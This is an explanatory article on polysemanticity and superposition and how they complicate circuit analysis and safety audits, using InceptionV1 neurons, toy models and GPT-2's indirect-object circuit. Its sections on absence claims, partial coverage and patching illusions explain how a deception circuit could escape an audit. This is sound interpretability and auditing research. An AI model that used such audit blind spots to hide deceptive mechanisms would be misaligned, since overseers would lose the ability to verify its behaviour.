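# How polysemanticity makes circuit analysis and safety auditing harder

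## What polysemanticity is and what an auditor asks of a circuit

A part of a neural network is polysemantic if it serves several unrelated purposes. A well-known example is a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in this field would like to describe a network part by part, but a part with several purposes has no single description. Safety auditors investigate whether a model has a biased, unsafe or undisclosed behaviour or objective. Those who look inside the model face the same difficulty, because they have to work out what a part does before judging whether it does harm.

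### Units, features and circuits

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

Most current language models are transformers. For each word or word fragment in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, while blocks of neurons transform the information at a single position. Because components only add to the stream, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes its value at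 any layer as the input's embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. Researchers can therefore multiply the matrices between an early component and a later one to get the direct effect of the first on the second, which they call a virtual weight.

A unit is any component that an analyst treats as one piece, such as a neuron or an attention head. A feature is a variable that the model itself represents and computes with. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of values across many neurons. Analysts want to know about features, but the units they can easily identify don't necessarily correspond to them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find components that do. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent and may or may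 not match a feature of the model.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that an analyst claims carries out a particular behaviour. Analysts usually test this claim by ablation, replacing a unit's activation with zero or an average value and observing what changes. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

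Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for at least two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. The causal condition excludes neurons that respond to a second concept without affecting what the model does about it. Such a response makes a neuron harder to label, but it doesn't make the neuron part of a second mechanism.

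### A neuron for cats and cars

The clearest early examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a visual property that triggers the neuron, the researchers generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images contained distinct, recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron has several separate triggers.

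A neuron that responds to several kinds of input can still represent a single concept. InceptionV1 also contains neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. Olah and colleagues traced these back through two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other and then feed into the same neuron. "Dog head" is a fair label for that neuron because both cases are dog heads.

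4e:55 becomes a problem for circuit analysis when it connects to another polysemantic neuron. Olah and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If a neuron with five meanings feeds a neuron with five other meanings, any upstream meaning might matter for any downstream one. That gives 25 possible connections, and a single weight represents them all. A large positive weight might exist because car fronts are evidence of a road, with the other 24 pairings as side effects, but an analyst can't tell this from the weight alone. Adding a third neuron with five meanings gives 125 possible paths through two weights.

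InceptionV1 also contains a case in which a clean signal becomes mixed from one layer to the next. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of forming a better car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the overlap isn't due to difficulty telling them apart. The researchers' explanation is that mixing the signals frees neurons for other work, and later layers can still recover which one was present as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

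An auditor tracing the car circuit finds one neuron in mixed4c that is easy to label as a car detector. In the next layer, the auditor looks at the images that excite each neuron most, sees dogs, and leaves those neurons out of the circuit. The resulting diagram connects the car detector to nothing after it. If the auditor includes those neurons and ablates them to test the circuit, both car and dog recognition suffer, which looks like evidence that the network handles the two together.

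### Three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition. The term now has a stricter sense, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it on purpose in very small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature's direction is its column in the matrix W. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds the feature's constant from b and applies the ReLU.

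When the features were active most of the time, the trained networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the networks represented extra features by using directions that were not perpendicular. Networks without the final ReLU never did this, because without it the interference between features always outweighs the benefit of representing more of them.

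A small example, with the constant b set to zero, shows how two neurons can represent three features and the drawback of doing so. The features, A, B and C, are equally important and equally rare. The best arrangement is a triangle with their directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.866) and C is (−0.5, −0.866). The two neurons have no ReLU of their own, so their values can be negative.

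| Active features | Values of the two neurons | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at strength 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With A alone, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. With A and B both at full strength, the reading for each is only 0.5. An auditor who monitors A's direction and sees 0.5 can't tell whether A was half present by itself or fully present with either B or C. Reading all the directions at once would distinguish these cases, if the auditor knows how many features there are and where they point. In the last row, all three features are at full strength and cancel exactly,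 so no reading of the neurons can distinguish this input from one that contains none of them.

This does little harm to the network's average performance because the features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active 99 times as often as exactly two. Training rewards average performance, so the network can do well despite errors on rare combinations, but an auditor may care most about one of those combinations.

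In the same example, ablating either neuron fails to remove exactly one feature and leave the others intact. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves A untouched but turns both B and C into the vector (−0.5, 0), so nothing later in the network can distinguish them. Setting the first neuron to zero removes A and leaves B and C weakened but distinct. Overlap also affects the connections between units, because some virtual weights, called interference weights, exist only because features share space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these weights as a central issue for any circuit analysis that aims to go beyond single examples.

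How much room does each feature get? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure this as capacity, the fraction of a dimension that belongs to a feature. For feature i, with direction Wᵢ, the formula is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds to this the interference from all the other features. In the triangle, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three capacities add up to two, the number of available dimensions.

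Scherlis and colleagues then studied how training divides a limited supply of capacity among features. In general, each feature receives capacity until a little more would reduce the loss by no more than it would if given to another feature. In a toy network simple enough to solve exactly, features above a certain importance λ get a whole dimension, features below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. Here k is the kurtosis of the feature values, a statistic that grows as features become rarer. For a feature that takes the values plus or minus some constant on 1% of inputs and is zero otherwise, k is 100, and features share dimensions across a fiftyfold range of importance. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

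Importance in this calculation means weight in the training loss, which is different from what an auditor means by importance. A behaviour that appears once in a million training examples may contribute almost nothing to the loss and still be the reason for the audit. If real models divide capacity in a similar way, the features behind such behaviour are more likely to share dimensions than to have their own. That is a big assumption, because the result depends on independent features and a network with a single layer of quadratic neurons.

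Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons, so the networks had to calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. Many neurons ended up with a large weight on one primary feature and smaller weights on one or more secondary features. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, and the mixture is visible only at lower activations. Analysts usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so they would identify the primary feature correctly but miss the secondary ones.

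### Polysemanticity from other causes

Toy networks show that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the polysemantic neurons in large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They also warn against treating the success of SAEs as proof of superposition, since dictionary methods can recover interpretable features from a network without it. An auditor who sees a polysemantic unit should therefore consider several other explanations.

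The network may have room for every feature but not line them up with its neurons. For example, two features might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons look polysemantic, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes recovers each feature in full. Scherlis and colleagues distinguish this case from true overlap and study only the overlap.

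Work by Lecomte and colleagues, which *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises, indicates that neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them to give every feature its own. Training can settle into this arrangement whether or not it helps the network's performance.

Sometimes a neuron responds to a mixture of inputs because the mixture is useful for the calculation. The product of two numbers x and y equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a network that has to multiply might well use neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. Such a neuron is better described as tracking a sum or difference, but someone who tests it by varying one input at a time will report that it responds to two unrelated things. More generally, a unit may track a single concept that people have no word for, and Barez and colleagues deliberately define "concept" to allow for this. The description of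 a unit can also change with the text used to test it, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as one of the alternative explanations for observations that motivate the superposition hypothesis.

In language models, a neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers seems to have two meanings. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), neurons that fire for every sense of a word mostly encode the word's form. A simple classifier could identify the word from these neurons with 85% accuracy, but accuracy for the word's sense was only 42%, and ablating the neurons had little effect on how the model handled senses. Such neurons shouldn't count as evidence of superposition, though an auditor can still mislabel them.

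The auditor's next step depends on the cause. If the axes are merely rotated, a change of axes is enough. For superposition, the auditor needs a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions, and for a word-form neuron, only a better label. PURE, a technique from Dreyer and colleagues that *Spectral Superposition* describes, works on the circuit instead of the activations. It divides a polysemantic neuron into several virtual units according to the upstream connections that activate it for each concept. This can separate two meanings that reach the neuron by different routes, even though its activation does not distinguish them.

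### Shared units and shared mechanisms

All of these remedies assume that there is something to separate, which is not always true. Two functions, related or not, are entangled when they share units or mechanisms so that one cannot be changed without changing the other. Entanglement can occur even without polysemantic neurons.

InceptionV1's curve detectors are about as clean as neurons get, each responding to curves at a particular angle. Detectors for circles and for spirals in later layers both depend on them, so ablating the curve detectors should make the network worse at recognizing both shapes. In the network's behavior, this would look just like the damage from ablating 4e:55, which would make it worse at recognizing both cats and cars. A finer unit of analysis could in principle separate the cat part of 4e:55 from the car part, but it would not help with the curve detectors, because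 circles and spirals are made of curves and the network computes the curves once for both.

An auditor who wants to remove something from a model has to know which of these situations applies. For example, a model might draft letters to job applicants and also score their applications. If the scores depend on an applicant's gender through a neuron that also responds to spreadsheet formatting, better units might let the auditor remove that dependence without affecting how the model handles formatting. If the model instead infers gender once and uses it for both the pronoun in the letter and the score, even a perfect dictionary will contain only one feature for gender, and deleting it would also remove the information the model needs to choose the pronoun. The auditor would have to find and cut the connection between gender and the score instead.

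### Presence and absence

Auditors ask whether a model contains a particular mechanism, such as one that uses gender to score applications. They also ask whether a whole kind of mechanism is absent, for example whether there is nothing anywhere in the model for deceiving its users. Overlapping features make the first question harder to answer and the second much harder.

One well-tested example is enough to establish presence. Olah and colleagues' case for curve detectors, which has seven parts, illustrates good testing. Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most, and the neurons respond as expected to synthetic curves. Rotating an image makes one detector stop responding and its neighbour start. The other three arguments come from the circuit. The incoming weights implement a recognisable method for finding curves, later neurons use the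 output as expected, and when the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their theory, the result behaved much like the original. Each of these tests would give less clear results on a polysemantic neuron, but an analyst could still build a case by starting with inputs that contain only one of the candidate features.

Olah and colleagues add that their evidence doesn't fully exclude a rare second stimulus for the same neurons. This barely weakens the claim that InceptionV1 detects curves. But the seven kinds of evidence would not be enough to certify that those neurons respond only to curves, because even a rare second stimulus would make that claim false.

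To show that something is absent from a model, an auditor needs a complete list of what to check. Elhage and colleagues make this the main safety argument for solving superposition. They point out that a model that knows about the world will have some representation of deception, so an auditor would usually want to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. That requires checking every feature. If each neuron stood for one feature, checking the neurons would be enough. But the network in the triangle example has three features and only two neurons, so a list of its neurons is not a complete list of its features.

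The auditor also can't make the list by finding features one at a time and removing each from the activations. Suppose the auditor identifies A in the triangle and removes the component along A's direction from every activation. B becomes (0, 0.866) and C becomes (0, −0.866). Both have lost their components along A, and together they now look like a single variable that can be positive or negative. Removing a feature makes the next one easier to find when the directions are at right angles, but it distorts the remaining features when the directions overlap.

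Testing on a narrow set of inputs can hide polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues observed that their networks often place features that occur together at right angles to one another, and let the overlap fall between features that rarely occur together. If a circuit is studied only on medical questions, for example, each unit may seem to do one thing because the other features that share it never come up. Such a result is useful for understanding how the model answers medical questions, but it gives little support to a claim about everything the model might do.

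Barez and colleagues describe the resulting error as one of partial coverage. In their hypothetical case, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and reports that the model has none, but the circuit is in the other 70%. In another, a team inspects the 1,000 SAE latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses one that contributes to deception despite its harmless description. They advise auditors to state the limits of the search in the claim itself, for instance by saying that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges in the top 10% by attribution score, an estimate of how much each contributes to the output. Such a claim is honest but much weaker than a regulator or a customer would like. Barez and colleagues also assume that someone could measure the 30% in their first case. As long as nobody knows how many features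 a large model has, nobody can calculate what percentage of them a search has covered.

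## Attention heads with several jobs: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" is one of the most studied in language models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it through the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet at an end-to-end explanation of a natural behaviour in a language model. Later researchers corrected parts of the explanation and found that many of the same heads also do other work, which matters to an auditor who wants to label or remove a head.

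### The circuit as of 2022

Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across sentences from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because other words can also follow.

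An attention head forms a query at each position in the text, compares it with a key from each position so far, and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. It then combines the values from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier heads can therefore influence a later head through its queries, keys or values.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers both numbered from zero.

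| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
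| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", the duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy whichever name they attend to.

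The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting outputs from sentences in which one signal was right and the other reversed. Reversing the position signal had the larger effect. With the name signal intact, it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" received the higher logit.

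Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated text by raising the logit of "B" after "A B … A". In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that in this circuit the heads' output instead serves as a pointer to the repeated name, but they did not work out how.

### Activation patching, step by step

They found the heads with a form of activation patching, in which an analyst runs a model on one input and inserts part of its computation from another. The basic method needs two inputs with different answers:

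- Sentence A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Sentence B: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

1. Run the model on A and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on B, but replace one head's output with the stored output from A, and let the later layers recompute.
3. Compare the logits with those from an ordinary run on B. If they shift towards "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

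The analyst can't tell from the shift whether the head acted on the output directly or through a later head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these effects. The analyst first chooses a receiver, which can be the final output or the queries, keys or values of a later head. The analyst then inserts the head's output from A again, but holds all the other heads at their values from B, and records the receiver's resulting value. In a final run on B, the analyst changes only the receiver, setting it to the recorded value.

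Wang and colleagues ran the model on ordinary IOI sentences and patched in activations from versions with three unrelated names, none repeated. Patching an important connection should lower the logit difference. They worked backward from the output, first finding the name movers and then the S-inhibition heads, which affect the name movers' queries. Next they found the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads' values, and finally the previous token heads.

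Patching shows that a head matters, but finding out what it does takes further tests. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then proposed three tests for the finished circuit. They ran the circuit on its own by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over the sentences with three unrelated names.

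The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, which makes its faithfulness 87%.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when an analyst removes the same heads from both. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one copy can be perfectly faithful, but if that copy is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model can still produce the answer. Since a 26-head circuit has too many subsets to check, Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets found by searching for the largest discrepancy. The first two methods found only small discrepancies. The search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads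 from several classes, and nobody could identify what they had in common.

Minimality requires every head to affect the logit difference, at least after some other heads are removed. All 26 heads met this requirement, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some of the backup name movers barely exceeded 1%.

The 87% faithfulness score is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any negative or backup name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so on this test it did at least as well as the circuit with twice as many heads, even though removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete. All these experiments also left the model's blocks of neurons in place. When Wang and colleagues removed every block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the heads reach 87%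 only with the help of a large amount of computation that nobody had explained.

A circuit can also match the model well on average but disagree with it on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits, including this one, explain the model's errors as well as its correct answers. That is closer to what an auditor needs, since audits are usually about failures.

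### Other work for the same heads

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a model also uses the circuit to answer questions about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and end with a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small does badly on such questions, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has a similar IOI circuit.

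Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit. In their place, the colour circuit had three heads that gather information about the question. Such overlap is not inevitable, since they also point to a published circuit for comparing numbers that shares almost nothing with the IOI circuit.

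GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced the four missing heads to attend to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit suggests they should, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, which supports the idea that both tasks use the same mechanism for choosing among alternatives.

A mover head that copies a name in one task and a colour in another performs the same operation in both. As with the curve detectors, the tasks are entangled even though the head is not polysemantic. A biased behaviour can share heads with a legitimate one in the same way.

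On the colour task, the inhibition heads attend to colours but spread their signal across both right and wrong answers. Patching them improved performance by about 1–3%, so a circuit made up only of heads that help with the task omits them, even though they are active.

Sometimes a head's label is wrong because the original task was too narrow. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers hedge the model's answer to avoid large losses when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general job. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the same process suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are predicting a name that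 has already appeared.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account by removing everything except copy suppression from the head's direct contribution to the output. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by how far the model's predictions moved from the original. They also inspected the head's weights and found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, a word the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. This is strong evidence for one main role, but an auditor can't tell from the 76.9% figure whether the rest of the effect comes from a second job or from an imprecise description of the first.

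How typical is a head with one main role? Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE per layer on the joined outputs of its 12 heads. Each latent's direction therefore splits into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the latent comes from that head. For latent i and head k, the share is

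hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

where dᵢₖ is the slice for head k. One of the researchers then read through the ten latents with the largest shares for every head. For 14 heads, all ten seemed closely related. The other 130, about 90%, appeared to do at least two different things.

The 90% figure depends on human judgement and could be too high or too low. A reader may miss what ten latents have in common, and ten latents may be too few to reveal a rare second job. Kissane and colleagues also warn that an SAE can learn misleading latents, but they confirmed one case without SAEs. The latents for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits in series such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and predicts the jumble of characters at the end of web addresses. The researchers built a test set for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one by one. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance most on both sets.

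Head 10.2 is also one of the backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, where it attends equally to both names and copies both. Copying digits and copying names might count as one job, but completing a web address is harder to include in it. Testing the head only on sentences about Mary and John would not have revealed that behavior.

### A circuit is relative to its prompts

Every circuit depends on the comparison the analyst sets up. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Both kinds of sentence call for a name at the end, so the averaged output of a head outside the circuit could still carry the information that a name comes next. The choice of measure can also hide what a head does. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, the logit difference doesn't change, and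 the head looks irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to represent mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. But all of their templates joined the two names with "and", so they could not see whether that word mattered. Kissane and colleagues found SAE latents that responded to repeated names according to whether the first occurrence came before or after an "and". They then changed the names and added text at the beginning and between the two occurrences, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and". Inserting the relevant attention outputs from these sentences preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside". Using a finer unit of analysis corrected the explanation of the circuit in this case, and the researchers confirmed the correction with an experiment that did not rely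 on the SAE.

Other researchers tested the circuit on variations of the prompts and found that the model reuses it with additional connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reviews this work and the colour experiment, concludes that one should assume neither that a circuit will be reused in a new setting nor that it will fail there.

Averages create a further problem for behaviour that is rare within the chosen prompts. Suppose a head changes the output by 5 nats on 1 prompt in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and a change of 5 nats in a logit difference multiplies the odds between two answers by about 148. The head's average effect is

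5 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005 nats.

An analyst who keeps only heads with an average effect above 0.01 nats will discard this head, whose average effect is one-twentieth of that threshold. But the head may determine what the model does on rare prompts.

A larger sample won't get the head past the threshold, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.0005. With 1,000 random prompts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them triggers the head. If exactly one does, the average is 0.005, still below the threshold. The analyst could instead rank heads by their largest effect on any single prompt, but would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. Writing prompts for the behaviour in question takes much less work, if the analyst can guess what triggers it.

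Real heads can also have uneven effects, though less extreme ones. McDougall and colleagues found that 5% of completions accounted for half of head 10.7's total benefit to the model, so the head's average benefit on those completions was ten times its overall average.

### Backup heads

Low scores can have a different cause. Path patching identified the three name movers as the heads with the largest positive direct effect on the answer, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. An auditor who saw only the ablation result would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

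Repeating path patching on the ablated model resolved the contradiction. Heads that had contributed little before were now raising the logit of the correct name, and the negative name movers were opposing it less. Wang and colleagues selected eight of the newly active heads as backup name movers. They guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

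McDougall and colleagues showed that later heads compensate for the removal of the name movers through at least two mechanisms. The first is copy suppression, in which the negative heads suppress a name because the name movers predict it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the logit of "Mary" recovers. This accounted for 39% of the compensation in later heads. The second mechanism involves the backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it themselves. Copy suppression also occurs, though more weakly, in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain the compensation.

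Analysts can account for this redundancy by measuring direct effects in the intact model, then ablating suspected components both separately and together. The problem isn't limited to GPT-2 small's heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for the IOI mechanism in six models at two positions in the text: the second mention of the repeated name and the end of the sentence. On its performance measure, 1 means perfect separation of right and wrong answers and 0.5 means chance. In five models, removing the mechanism at one position left performance between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing it at both reduced performance to 0.55 or less.

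Ablating every possible backup head also disrupts other behaviors when the backups are polysemantic. Removing head 10.2 as a precaution, for instance, would also impair the model's ability to copy digits and complete web addresses. Heads that seem to duplicate each other may also differ on other inputs. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in layer 5 that looked redundant. Head 5.1 mainly continues a repetition when at least two words match, while 5.5 usually needs only one. When the researchers broke the longer matches, 5.1 almost stopped attending to the repeated text, but 5.5 still attended to it.

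### The patching illusion

If a head has several jobs, an auditor may prefer to patch just one direction in its output and leave the rest alone. But patching a direction can change the model's answer in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

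For example, suppose two numbers in an activation are (1, 0) when the answer is "Mary" and (−1, 0) when it is "John". The first number tracks the answer, but no later layer uses it. Setting the second number to 1 would push the output towards "Mary", but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so the model must compute its answer elsewhere.

An analyst now patches the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from a "Mary" sentence into a "John" sentence. The activation's component along that direction changes from −0.71 to 0.71, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now 1 and the output shifts to "Mary". The patch uses information that has no effect to switch on a pathway that is normally dormant, so the model only appears to store the answer along the diagonal.

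Two checks reveal the mistake. Patching either number alone has no effect, because the first number doesn't influence later layers and the second is 0 in both sentences. The patched activation (0, 1) also never occurs on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues argue that claims based on subspace patching need additional evidence, but they don't reject the method.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a search for illusions can reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their interventions.

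The objection is partly right, because real models are seldom as clean as the two-number example. Later layers may depend slightly on the first number, and the second may vary a little on ordinary inputs, so someone has to decide how weak a connection must be to count as none. But the disagreement over the label doesn't make a successful patch sufficient on its own. An auditor who used the diagonal direction as a monitor would be watching a pathway that the model doesn't use.

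### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even after an analyst has ruled out backups and illusions, more than one explanation may remain. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The two procedures give the same output for all four possible input pairs, so only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses.

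Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether internal evidence is enough to identify a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not help either, because more than one algorithm passed the causal tests and the same algorithm could match different subspaces.

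If every circuit that passes the tests uses an applicant's gender, an auditor can report that the model uses gender without knowing which circuit is right. But if one passing circuit avoids gender and another relies on it, the auditor can't use the first to clear the model. A typical analysis stops after finding one circuit that passes, and in a large model nobody can list all the alternatives.

The results come from very small networks, and there may be less ambiguity with coarser units, such as whole attention heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of heads sufficient for the IOI task, using a threshold of 0.9 on its own scale. It tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. In each of the Stanford models, exactly one pair of heads met the threshold.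 In OpenAI's model, no pair scored above 0.466, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. So a model can have a unique smallest sufficient set, at least for whole heads and this threshold, but a circuit found in one model may not carry over to another with the same behaviour.

### Five dimensions for evaluating a claim

No single test catches all these errors. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms along five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Some of these names overlap confusingly with those in the original IOI study.

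Attribution faithfulness is how closely the importance scores that a method assigns to components match the measured effects of intervening on them. It matters most for methods that estimate effects to save time. A finding is stable if it survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase. The original account of the position signal would have failed a stability test that replaced "and" with "alongside".

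An explanation meets the human interpretability criterion if it helps people predict or repair the model better than they could without it. Wang and colleagues tried a similar test. Because their circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence instead mentioned the already repeated name a third time, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

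The survey uses "completeness" to mean how much of the behaviour the identified components explain. One measure of it is coverage, the fraction of prompts on which the components have an effect above some minimum. Coverage wouldn't help an auditor find the head that acts on 1 prompt in 10,000, since its coverage is only 0.01%. Barez and colleagues also recommend analysing the inputs that an explanation covers poorly, which gives an auditor a better chance of finding such a head.

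Causal validity combines sufficiency, necessity and specificity. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when only the identified components are active, and the IOI circuit scores 0.87. Necessity is the share that is lost when an analyst ablates those components. The three name movers score only 0.05 on necessity because backup heads take over when they are ablated, so a component can have a low necessity score and still be active in the intact model.

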